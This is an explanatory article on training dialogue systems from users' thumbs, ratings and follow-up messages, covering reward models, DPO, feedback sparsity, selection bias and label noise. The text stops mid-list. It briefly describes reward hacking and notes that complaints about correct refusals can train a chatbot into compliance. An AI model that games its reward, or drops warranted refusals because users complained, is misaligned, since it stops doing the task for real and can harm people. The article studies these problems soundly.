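# Reinforcement learning from user feedback in dialogue systems, and why it fits the average user

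## How a chatbot is trained on its users' reactions

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person by text or voice, such as a chatbot like ChatGPT or a telephone service that looks up bus times. Developers can improve such a system by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well the action went, and shifts toward actions that bring higher rewards. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but a conversation has no score, so developers have to get the number from people. The most readily available people are the users, who press a thumbs-up button, complain, rephrase the question or leave.

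Training dialogue systems on user feedback is an older idea than large language models, the text-trained programs behind today's chatbots. In *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, Su, Gašić and Young (2018) worked on a spoken system that helped callers find restaurants in Cambridge. Its reward was 20 points for a successful conversation, minus one point per turn. They already had trouble telling whether a conversation had succeeded, because often only the caller knew the goal of the call.

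### One exchange, followed through the loop

A user types "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The chatbot replies that yes, water is wet. The user writes back: "I said YES or NO only." (The example comes from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026).)

The dialogue policy is the part of the system that chose the reply. It gives each possible reply a probability based on the conversation so far, so the same question can get different answers on different days. The developers' software turns the user's reaction, here a complaint, into a reward, say 0 where a satisfied user would have produced a 1. Training then adjusts the policy so that the full sentence becomes a little less likely after a request of this kind, and a bare "YES" a little more likely. The adjusted policy applies to everyone who uses the chatbot afterwards, not only the user who complained.

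In practice, developers collect many exchanges before they update the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the cycle for ChatGPT. The model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and the update makes higher-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness and safety, among other things. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

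A thumbs-up, a heart or a star rating is explicit feedback, which the user gives in order to judge the reply. Implicit feedback is evidence of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in ordinary behaviour, such as rephrasing a request or abandoning a conversation. The complaint about YES or NO is also implicit, because that user was trying to get an answer rather than rate the reply. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts corrections as explicit, along with ratings, and keeps "implicit" for passive traces such as clicks and time spent. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses "implicit" for what users write in their follow-up messages. This wider sense suits chatbots better, because much of what users think of a reply shows up in their next message.

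### From choices to scores

Users react to only a small share of replies, but training needs a reward for every reply. Developers therefore usually train a second model, the reward model, on the feedback they have, so that it can score any reply, including those no one has rated. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly.

The training data usually consists of preference pairs, each containing two replies to the same conversation, with one marked as better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example in which two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that a recent source is worth checking. The person judging preferred the longer answer.

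A pair gives an order but no numbers. To get numbers, developers assume that the chance of someone preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two replies' rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a short reply has a reward of 2 and a detailed reply has a reward of 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people will pick the short reply 73 times in 100. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, and equal rewards would give 50 in 100.

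In training, developers use the formula in reverse, starting with people's choices and looking for the rewards that make those choices most probable. If 73 out of 100 people chose the short reply, the best fit gives it a reward about 1 higher than the other reply's.

The formula contains a term for each reply but none for the person choosing. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that this assumes every rater has the same underlying preferences. Under that assumption, the 27 people who chose the detailed reply differ from the other 73 only by chance, though they may in fact prefer detail.

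### From scores to a changed policy

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to push the policy toward whatever scores highest. Developers hold back from doing quite that. The reward model is an estimate, reliable mainly for replies similar to those it was trained on, and a policy under no restraint can drift to odd replies that score well without being good. This is reward hacking: raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. So the objective includes a charge for moving away from the starting policy, the KL penalty:

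expected reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

The expected reward is the average score of the new policy's replies. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's replies. A policy that has not changed has a divergence of 0. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes the divergence.

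In this example, the same two replies have rewards of 2 and 1, the starting policy gives each one half the time, and β is 0.5.

| Share of short replies | Expected reward | KL divergence | Reward − 0.5 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 88% | 1.88 | 0.33 | 1.72 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.65 |

Always giving the short reply earns the most reward, but the divergence penalty outweighs the extra reward, so the best policy gives it 88% of the time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general solution, in which each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). With β at 2, the short reply's share would be only 62%, and with β at 0.1 it would be above 99.9%. The preferences are 73 to 27 in every case, but a low β makes the chatbot give the majority's preferred reply almost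 every time.

To reach this optimum in a real language model, a reinforcement learning algorithm must repeatedly generate replies, score them and adjust the policy slightly, which is expensive and often unstable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, doesn't need a separate reward model. It uses the solution above to calculate the rewards from the best policy. Up to a constant, a reply's reward is β times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. In the example, the short reply went from 50% to 88% and the detailed one from 50% to 12%. The two logarithms differ by 2, and multiplying by β, which is one half here, gives the original reward gap of 1. The constant is the same for both replies, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, and developers can train the policy directly on preference pairs. Each update makes the preferred reply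 more likely relative to the rejected one, with the largest changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO is simpler to run, but it uses the same formula and so has no term for the person either.

### Annotators and users

The mathematics is the same whoever chooses the better reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training chatbots on human judgements, paid annotators have usually made the choices. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, and a ranking of nine replies yields 36 preference pairs. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with each other on which reply was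 better about 73% of the time, and to save money OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

These contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to infer what the user wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they could get it wrong. Users know more about what they need, such as whether they have an oven when they ask for a recipe. That is the main argument for learning from users, along with cost. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes large-scale annotation as slow, expensive and often a poor reflection of real use.

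Annotators have advantages over users because they judge every item they are given, follow written instructions and see the candidate replies side by side. A user normally sees only one reply, so their reaction produces no preference pair. Pairs are not essential, though. *WildReward* (2026) reports reward models trained directly on users' reactions that match or beat conventional ones on standard tests. But users' reactions still have not made paid reviewers redundant. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) describes contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations under the name Project Lily.

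### Sparse, noisy and complex

Someone who asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet, and gets advice that works, gains nothing by pressing the thumbs-up button. Explicit feedback of this kind is therefore very sparse. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, sampled 40,000 sessions from a Chinese AI assistant and found 65 presses of the dislike button. The same sessions contained more than 15,000 repeated or rephrased requests. Such implicit feedback attracts so much interest because it is far more common.

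Reactions are also noisy, meaning they don't always match what the user thought of the reply. A user may tap a rating by accident while scrolling. A caller may say that a system helped because saying no would seem rude, and Su and colleagues list politeness among the reasons why real users' ratings mislead. Their paid test callers misreported too, some because they had forgotten part of the task and some because they worried that a bad rating would affect their pay. Implicit feedback can also be misread. Copying a reply suggests approval, but *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that a satisfied user may have no reason to copy anything, so the absence of a copy proves little. A user may share a reply because they admired it or because they wanted to complain about it to a friend.

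Even an honest, deliberate reaction combines several judgements into one. For example, a user might ask when the pharmacy closes, get the right time at the end of three cheerful paragraphs, and press thumbs-down. The user may have disliked the length, the cheerfulness, or the news that the pharmacy had already closed. The reward model receives a single mark against the whole reply, including the correct closing time. Written reactions are often no clearer. Sharma and colleagues quote "wrong" and "The flow is not natural" as typical. The South African preference pair has the same problem with a favourable judgement. The winning answer was correct, longer and more cautious, and nothing in the pair shows which of those qualities made it win.

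Noise from accidental presses tends to cancel out as data accumulate, at least if the presses fall equally on good and bad replies. But training averages real differences between people, and the resulting preference may not match anyone's.

### Generalisation and over-generalisation

Every learning system is supposed to generalise, that is, to perform well on cases absent from its training data. Otherwise, a chatbot could answer only the questions it was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues found, for example, that InstructGPT could often follow instructions in languages other than English, even though more than 96% of its training data was in English.

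Over-generalisation means applying a behaviour learned from the whole population to every user, including those who want something else. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives a made-up example in which 60% of annotators like direct answers, 40% like answers with careful caveats, and the trained model is direct with everybody. The 40% want a different reply to the same question, which is not an error that better data would correct. The model cannot tell them apart from the rest.

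*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) uses "overgeneralization" more narrowly, to describe one person's instruction spreading to situations where it does not belong, as when a request to leave emojis out of emails to the boss also removes them from messages to friends. When feedback is pooled, overgeneralization means that behaviour spreads from some users to others.

A reward model can predict new people's choices well on average and still over-generalise. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the new annotators' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for annotators whose choices they had trained on. This small drop is good evidence that the scores carry over to new people on average. But an accuracy near 70% could equally come from a model that is occasionally wrong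 about everyone or one that is always wrong about the same three people in ten.

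## Which reactions to collect and how rarely they come

If a chatbot keeps disappointing the same three users in ten, its developers need evidence about those users specifically to fix it. The evidence can come from a button under each reply, a rating form at the end of the session, the user's next message, or later behaviour such as buying a product or coming back the next day. These sources differ in how often and how soon they provide evidence, how clearly it relates to a particular reply, and which users it comes from.

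| Reaction | Frequency | Delay | What it refers to | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button under a reply | Often under 1% of replies | Seconds | One reply, but no particular part of it | Users who notice the button and bother to press it |
| Rating at the end of a session | At most one per session | Minutes | The whole session | Users who stay to the end and answer |
| Follow-up message | Roughly 8% to 18% of messages contain an opinion | Seconds to minutes | Usually the last reply, in words that need interpreting | Users who carry on the conversation |
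| Purchase or return visit | Known for every user, since staying away also counts | Hours to weeks | Everything the user experienced, along with price, need and habit | Everyone |

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google's own programming software. The 372 developers in the sample sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 replies, or 0.6%, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model that sorted the messages by sentiment labelled about 7% negative and 1% positive, which gave about 13 times as many signals as the buttons. The text was harder to interpret, though. The model's labels matched human judgement in 75% of the cases the researchers checked, and the model often mistook pasted error messages for complaints until the researchers added a step to set the pasted text aside.

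Return visits were the least informative. Developers whose messages were more positive in one four-week period were more likely to use the assistant in the next, but the correlation was only 0.15. An annoyed developer may come back because the job requires it, or a developer may stay away because the problem is solved. Even when a return does reflect satisfaction, it follows dozens of replies and doesn't show which of them helped. Purchases have the same weakness, since a customer may buy because of the price even if the chatbot was unhelpful.

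### How little a button reveals about one person

If users give a heart to 0.1% of replies, about the rate Meta has seen, a user who receives 300 replies gives 300 × 0.001 = 0.3 hearts on average. About 74% of such users (0.999³⁰⁰) give none, about 22% give exactly one, and fewer than 4% give two or more.

Collecting ten hearts from one person takes 10,000 replies on average, or nearly three years at 300 replies a month, and even ten hearts would be weak evidence of that person's tastes. But a million such users produce about 300,000 hearts every month, which is plenty for training a reward model on the tastes of the population as a whole.

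The 74% holds only if everyone presses at the same rate. If a few people press often and most never do, the share who give nothing is higher. The Google ratings appear to be uneven in this way. The 372 developers gave two hundred ratings in nine weeks, about one for every two people, but the ratings came from only about 120 conversations. So at most about 120 developers gave a rating, and at least two thirds gave none. Follow-up text yielded about eight signals per developer over the same period, which is still not much but might be enough to notice that someone keeps complaining about long answers.

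### Correcting for rebalanced data

Rare reactions also cause problems when developers train on the whole population. If 1,000 out of a million replies get a heart, a model that always predicts "no heart" is right 99.9% of the time but has learned nothing about which replies people like. To correct for this, developers often keep all 1,000 replies with hearts and only 9,000 of the other 999,000, so that replies with hearts make up 10% of the training data.

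A model trained on this data greatly overestimates how often users give hearts. For an average reply it predicts 10%, when the real rate is 0.1%. The error is easiest to correct in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Keeping one in 111 of the replies without hearts multiplies the odds of a heart by 111. The natural logarithm of 111 is about 4.7, so the correction is:

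true log-odds = predicted log-odds − 4.7

| Model's prediction | Log-odds | After correction | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.2 | −6.9 | 0.10% |
| 20% | −1.4 | −6.1 | 0.22% |
| 50% | 0 | −4.7 | 0.89% |

The correction doesn't change the order of the replies, so developers who only want to rank them can skip it. The correction matters when they use the predicted rate as a reward and add it to other scores or weigh it against the KL penalty. The best reply in the table leads the worst by 40 percentage points before correction and by 0.8 afterwards. A policy trained on the uncorrected rates would favor replies likely to get hearts far more strongly than the developers intended. If the reward is the log-odds, the correction shifts it by the same amount for every reply, so the trained policy stays the same.

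The correction restores the population's average rate of hearts, which may not match any individual user's rate. For a user who gives hearts to 1% of replies, the right shift would be about −2.4. With an average of 0.3 hearts per user, developers cannot estimate a separate shift for most users.

### Training a reward model on follow-up messages

Follow-up messages are common enough to replace annotators' preference pairs, and *WildReward* is a detailed attempt to do this. The researchers had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. When the researchers read a sample, they found that most of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous reply.

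The measured rate of feedback depends on what counts as feedback. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis that found feedback in fewer than 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Liu and colleagues marked more feedback in a set of chats than earlier annotators had in the same set.

To build the training set, the *WildReward* team had the language model gpt-oss-120b read each exchange and place the user's next message in one of five categories: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement, or explicit satisfaction. Their instructions told the model to choose neutral unless it had strong evidence for something else. The team then made two repairs:

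- **Missing praise.** If a neutral message closely resembled, in meaning, a message with positive feedback within two turns of it, they relabelled it as positive. This added about 12,000 examples and increased the positive ones by 29%.
- **Unfair complaints.** Some users had asked for something harmful, received a refusal and complained. The team found and corrected 572 labels of this kind.

Discarding the remaining neutral messages left 186,000 examples. Not all of the labels record what a user thought, because the instructions also allowed the language model to label an unclear message by its own assessment of the reply's quality.

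These examples are single replies graded from 1 (rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The Bradley–Terry model requires pairs of replies, so the team used ordinal regression instead. For each reply, the reward model estimates the probability that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and training penalises confident mistakes on each estimate. The score is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities. For example, a reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 2.6. Ordinal regression uses the order of the grades without assuming that the step from rejection to correction is as large as the step from correction to engagement.

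The team compared their larger reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, with eight conventional ones, some almost nine times its size. The tests measure how often a reward model picks the better reply.

| Test | *WildReward* | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, a general test | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench Hard, where style and length can mislead | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE Correctness, on factual accuracy | 65.6% | 64.4% |
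| PPE Human, on people's preferences | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

The model did best at telling right answers from wrong ones that looked good. It was slightly worse than the best conventional model at predicting what people prefer. Perhaps users write back mainly when something is wrong, and rarely to say they would have liked a different tone.

With just 572 corrected complaints, the smaller version of the reward model scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without them. But the correction also made the model worse at handling harmless requests. It scored the helpful answer above a refusal 72% of the time, down from 97% without the correction.

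The reward model was also useful for training a chatbot. The team had Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, write eight replies to each of 20,000 prompts. The reward model selected the best and worst reply to each prompt, and the team trained the chatbot on these pairs with DPO. Its average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model selected the pairs. When the chatbot wrote all its replies before training began, the average reached only 58.6.

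With the amount of data held constant, drawing it from ten times as many people consistently produced a better reward model. The variety helps the model learn what people want in general, but each person contributes a tenth as much data, which leaves less for learning individual tastes. In one test, which checked whether scores were comparable across conversations, two of the researchers removed as noise any complaints they thought reflected personal preference rather than a poor reply. *WildReward* scored well on the remaining examples, but that result doesn't measure how well it serves people with unusual tastes.

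### Dividing one rating among many turns

A customer who spends six turns trying to get a refund and then gives the session one star may have received five good replies and one terrible one. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each turn contributed to the result. The crudest method is to copy the rating to every turn, which marks the five good replies as failures.

*Turn-Level User Satisfaction Estimation in E-commerce Customer Service* (Liang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for estimating satisfaction after every turn that needs only a rating of the whole session. The goal was to send human staff to unhappy customers before they gave up. The data had 840 satisfying and 454 dissatisfying sessions, with no ratings of single turns.

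Their model reads a session turn by turn and gives each turn a positive or negative number, the change in satisfaction. The running total is the satisfaction so far. In training, the model scores one satisfying and one dissatisfying session, chosen at random. It gets a reward of 1 if the satisfying session has the higher total and −1 if it has the lower, so nobody has to decide the correct number for each turn. Suppose the model gives the turns of the satisfying session +0.1, +0.4 and +0.3, a total of 0.8, and those of the other session +0.1, −0.2 and −0.6, a total of −0.7. The reward is then 1.

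A standard algorithm called REINFORCE then uses the reward to adjust the numbers. The model draws each number at random from a range around its current estimate. A reward of 1 makes all the numbers it drew more likely, and a reward of −1 makes them less likely. A single comparison therefore credits or blames every turn alike, and differences between turns emerge over many comparisons. The number for a repeated question that appears mostly in dissatisfying sessions drifts downward, while the number for a greeting that opens both kinds of session should change little.

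On sessions kept out of training, the model gave a satisfying session a higher total than a dissatisfying one about 86% of the time. It also beat models trained directly on session ratings, and its lead grew as the researchers hid more of the final turns. They had no turn ratings to compare against, so they could not check whether the model attributed dissatisfaction to the right turn. The turn scores are also averages over customers. "You want to return the blue coat, is that right?" may reassure one person and irritate another, and the model can distinguish them only if something in the conversation shows the difference.

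Another option is to pay people to rate the turns. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, objected to questions at the end of a call because they can be intrusive and users may not cooperate. They used 200 calls to a bus information line in which three experts had rated the conversation after every turn, from 1 to 5. A model trained on those ratings then estimated the quality of new calls, and the reward was:

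reward = 5 × (quality − 1) − number of turns

A six-turn call receives a reward of 14 if its quality is 5 and −6 if its quality is 1. Paid callers then tried a restaurant-finding system trained on this reward. It completed as many tasks as a system trained on callers' reports of success, and the callers seemed slightly more satisfied. Training on the callers' own satisfaction ratings worked about as well.

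Ultes and colleagues preferred expert ratings because users' own ratings vary so much. Some of that variation is noise, but some may be real disagreement between callers about what a good call is, and taking the median of three expert ratings removes both.

### Those who react and those who do not

When the users who react aren't a random sample, missing reactions can skew the measured approval rate as well as reduce the amount of data. Suppose 80% of 100,000 replies satisfy the user, and that satisfied users press a button 0.2% of the time and dissatisfied users 2% of the time. The developers receive 160 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down, so measured approval is about 29%. Collecting ten times as many ratings would reduce the random error in that figure without correcting the bias.

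Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because whether a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system with 34% approval in the raw ratings and 83% after correction, though these figures come from an earlier filing of their own. They also ran a controlled test on a public dataset of replies that GPT-4 had scored, simulating users who were more likely to react to some topics and to bad replies. The raw average differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points.

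Their correction groups conversations by topic, estimates the quality within each group, and weights the groups by their share of all conversations instead of their share of the feedback. It also allows for satisfied and dissatisfied users reacting at different rates. When the researchers supplied rough estimates of how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points. Without those estimates, versions of the method still had errors of 22 to 33 points.

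Developers can't tell from the counts alone what share of replies satisfied users. The 160 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down above would also arise if only half the replies were satisfying and users rated 0.32% of the replies that satisfied them and 0.8% of those that didn't. To choose between the two explanations, developers need outside information, such as a survey of a random sample of users.

Some users are also more likely to give feedback than others. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to have pressed the thumbs buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments. Both links were weak, and the respondents were mostly young early adopters, some recruited on AI forums, so the survey is only suggestive.

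If one group of users reacts more often than another, however, the feedback can favour what the minority prefers. Say 70 of 100 users like detailed replies and react to 1% of what they receive, while the other 30 like short ones and react to 5%. If each user receives 100 replies, the first group produces 70 reactions and the second 150, so the minority supplies 68% of the feedback. A pooled reward model fits the average reaction, so it may learn to favour short replies even though most users prefer detailed ones. Weighting by topic would not help if both groups ask about the same things.

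### Why people leave the buttons alone

Better design might persuade more people to react. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied the question with eBay, which funded the work and employs two of the researchers. They inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that eight had no feedback tool. In the rest, the buttons were often hard to find because they were inside a menu or appeared only when the user hovered over a reply or held a finger on it. Labels such as "Report" left it unclear what the user should report. Forms seldom mentioned any benefit to the user, and some eBay users the researchers later interviewed doubted that anyone would read their comments.

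Most products also gave no indication of whether feedback would change the system for everyone or only for the person giving it. That matters because someone who thinks a thumbs-down will adjust their own chatbot may use it for a correct reply that was too long, while someone who thinks they are reporting a fault may not.

The researchers tested a clickable mock-up with 13 eBay users. It had visible thumbs buttons with a text label, a choice of eight common problems, an optional comment box, and a thank-you message with a link to withdraw the feedback. Everyone noticed the thumbs when they were below the AI's output, and several people said the thank-you message made them think eBay would take their comments seriously. Participants disagreed about whether they were rating the latest output or the whole feature, and some who had a serious problem to report skipped the thumbs because they thought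 they were just a simple vote. Most did not mind eBay attaching their user ID to the feedback, which is encouraging for personalisation because training a personalised reward model requires knowing who gave each reaction.

eBay plans to use a version of the design. But the participants were acting out scenarios in a paid interview, so the study cannot show how much more feedback the design would bring in from people who are busy shopping.

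Sharma and colleagues tested a working interface, though also in a study setting. They first interviewed 16 regular chatbot users about what stops them from giving good feedback. The obstacles included difficulty checking whether an answer was right and putting a complaint into words. They then built FeedbackGPT, a chatbot interface with aids for each obstacle, and had 20 people do one task with it and another with ordinary ChatGPT. The participants gave more frequent and better feedback with FeedbackGPT.

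A redesign would have to increase reactions by a very large factor to make the buttons informative about individual users. Even if it raised the share of replies that get a heart tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, a user who received 300 replies would give only three hearts on average.

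## How to separate preference from noise in a reaction

A user asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe and responds to it with "No, that's no good." The recipe may contain an error, such as boiling the pasta for two hours. The user may have wanted to make fresh pasta from flour and eggs and forgotten to say so. Or the recipe may be fine, and this user just prefers shorter ones. If the chatbot had refused a dangerous request, the same complaint could come from someone who should not have received an answer.

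### Four meanings of a complaint

| What happened | A clearer complaint | Useful change | Who should get the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer was wrong | "Pasta doesn't take two hours" | Correct the fact | Everyone |
| The request was unclear | "I meant fresh pasta" | Ask what the user means, or cover both readings | Everyone who asks as vaguely |
| The user has a different taste | "Too long" | Write shorter recipes | This user and others who share the taste |
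| The chatbot rightly refused | "Just tell me how to get into his account" | Keep refusing, perhaps with a better explanation | Everyone |

A simple training pipeline gives all four replies the same low reward. The low reward helps when the answer was wrong. When the complaint was about length, it also shortens recipes for people who like detail, and when the chatbot was right to refuse, it teaches the chatbot to comply.

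Taste and unclear requests account for much of the disagreement about replies. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several paid annotators had compared the same replies. The annotators clearly disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers examined samples of these pairs and often found more than one cause. Length played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements, an unclear request in 20% and 22%, and errors in the replies in only 14% and 24%. The proportions may differ for users, who can ignore a reply they mildly dislike.

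*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for disagreement that comes from mistakes, inattention or unclear instructions. It treats disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as signal, which researchers should record and study. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds the practical test of whether a model can learn the variation. A model can learn variation that follows a pattern, such as a user objecting to every long reply, but not random variation, such as accidental taps.

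Complaints about refusals also follow a pattern, but a low rating on a refusal is poor evidence that the model should have answered. In the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Adding an explanation raised their average satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, so part of the displeasure was about how the system refused. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that the way a model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate users thought the reply was, while whether the user's purpose was harmless or harmful explained 0.04%.

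### Polite thanks for a failure

Praise can also mislead. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a small language model shopped in a simulated online store and was trained each night on the day's successes. A second model judged success from the simulated customer's reaction. Some customers gave up politely, with messages such as "thank you so much for trying to help me!", and the second model sometimes scored these as full approval. In three of the five runs, the shopping model learned from between one and three such messages and almost entirely stopped buying after the first night.

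Kongsilp then built a reader that scores a reaction only if it is a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8% with the older reader. However, it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% before. Four of five runs trained with the new reader did nearly as well for two weeks as runs trained on the true outcomes, but with few examples to learn from, their performance had declined by day 60. A system trained with such a strict reader would also learn more from blunt users than from people who hint.

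Reading a reaction correctly does not help when the user is mistaken. In a second test, simulated customers asked an agent to change bookings and orders but could not see whether it had done so. The reader understood their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the resulting lessons were failures.

### What random errors do to the estimate

Suppose a user prefers reply A to reply B 80% of the time, and errors flip 20% of the recorded choices. Some votes for A survive and some votes for B turn into votes for A, so the share of A in the data is:

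0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two replies is the log-odds of preferring one to the other. The true gap is ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39, but the gap estimated from the data is ln(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75. The last column of the table shows how often the best policy gives reply A, assuming the starting policy gives each reply half the time and the KL penalty has a β of 0.5.

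| Flipped labels | Share of A in the data | Estimated reward gap | Share of A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 | 94% |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 82% |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

A stays ahead as long as errors flip fewer than half the labels and affect both replies equally, but the policy moves less than it should, as if β were higher. Uneven errors are more dangerous because they can reverse the ranking. If 60% of choices favour A, and errors flip 30% of those but none of the choices for B, A's share drops to 42%. Polite thanks after a failure are an uneven error, because they cause bad outcomes to be labelled good but rarely the reverse.

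Developers who know the flip rate, ε, can undo the shrinkage. If q is the share of A in the data, the true share is (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε), which here gives (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.8. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the equivalent for DPO, which changes the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

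At a flip rate of 50%, the denominator is zero and nothing can recover the preference. According to the guide, most real annotation noise falls between 5% and 20%.

The correction also magnifies chance variation. Estimating the 80% as precisely as clean labels would allow takes almost four times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, and nearly 40 times as many at 40%. A company that collects 300,000 hearts a month has enough data for this, but the average developer in the Google study produced eight signals in nine weeks, which is too few to make up the difference.

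### When a correction removes a minority

The flip rate is hard to know because real disagreement can produce the same counts as error. A 68% share for A could come from users who prefer A 80% of the time and whose labels are wrong 20% of the time, or from 100 users with perfect labels, 68 of whom prefer A and 32 of whom prefer B. If developers apply the 20% correction to the second group, they conclude that 80% prefer A. If they assume a flip rate of 32%, they conclude that everyone prefers A and treat the 32 labels for B as errors.

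Finding the wrong labels one at a time runs into a similar difficulty. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on how well anyone can do this from a single label per comparison. If a label is equally likely to be right or flipped, even someone who knows the true reward gap will misjudge it with a probability of at least:

1 / (1 + e^gap)

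For a gap of 1.39, that is 20%. Only lopsided comparisons, where nearly everyone would choose the same reply, reveal a flip reliably.

Luo and colleagues' method gives every comparison a weight between 0 and 1. It first trains a policy with ordinary DPO, then lowers the weight of labels that strongly conflict with that policy and trains again. A weight of one half cancels a label's effect, and a weight of zero reverses the label. When they flipped between 10% and 30% of the labels in a dataset, a model trained this way did not get worse as the share of flipped labels rose, while one trained with ordinary DPO got steadily worse.

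The researchers knew those flipped labels were errors because they had planted them. But honest labels from a user with unusual tastes also contradict a policy fitted to everyone. If the method were applied to pooled user feedback, it could reverse those labels and train the chatbot to do the opposite of what that user asked for.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a question can help separate error from disagreement, because a person with a settled taste should give the same answer again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 cases, or 68%.

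A 68% repeat rate is what we would expect if each person had a fixed preference and recorded it wrongly 20% of the time on each occasion. Two choices match when both are right or both are wrong, which gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. People repeated 74% of the choices they had called "much better" but only 59% of those they had called "slightly better". The researchers therefore used only the strong preferences to build and test their reward model. This made the data less noisy but left out mild preferences, and a liking for shorter sentences or a warmer tone may often be mild.

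Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers don't measure a preference at all. In one dataset, the same annotator rated an exchange of greetings ("Hello", answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?") at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange:

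- **No opinion.** In 25 cases, like the greeting, the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. The researchers would drop or downweight such ratings.
- **An opinion formed on the spot.** In 14 cases, people could reasonably judge the reply in more than one way. One annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. Here the researchers recommend asking better questions.
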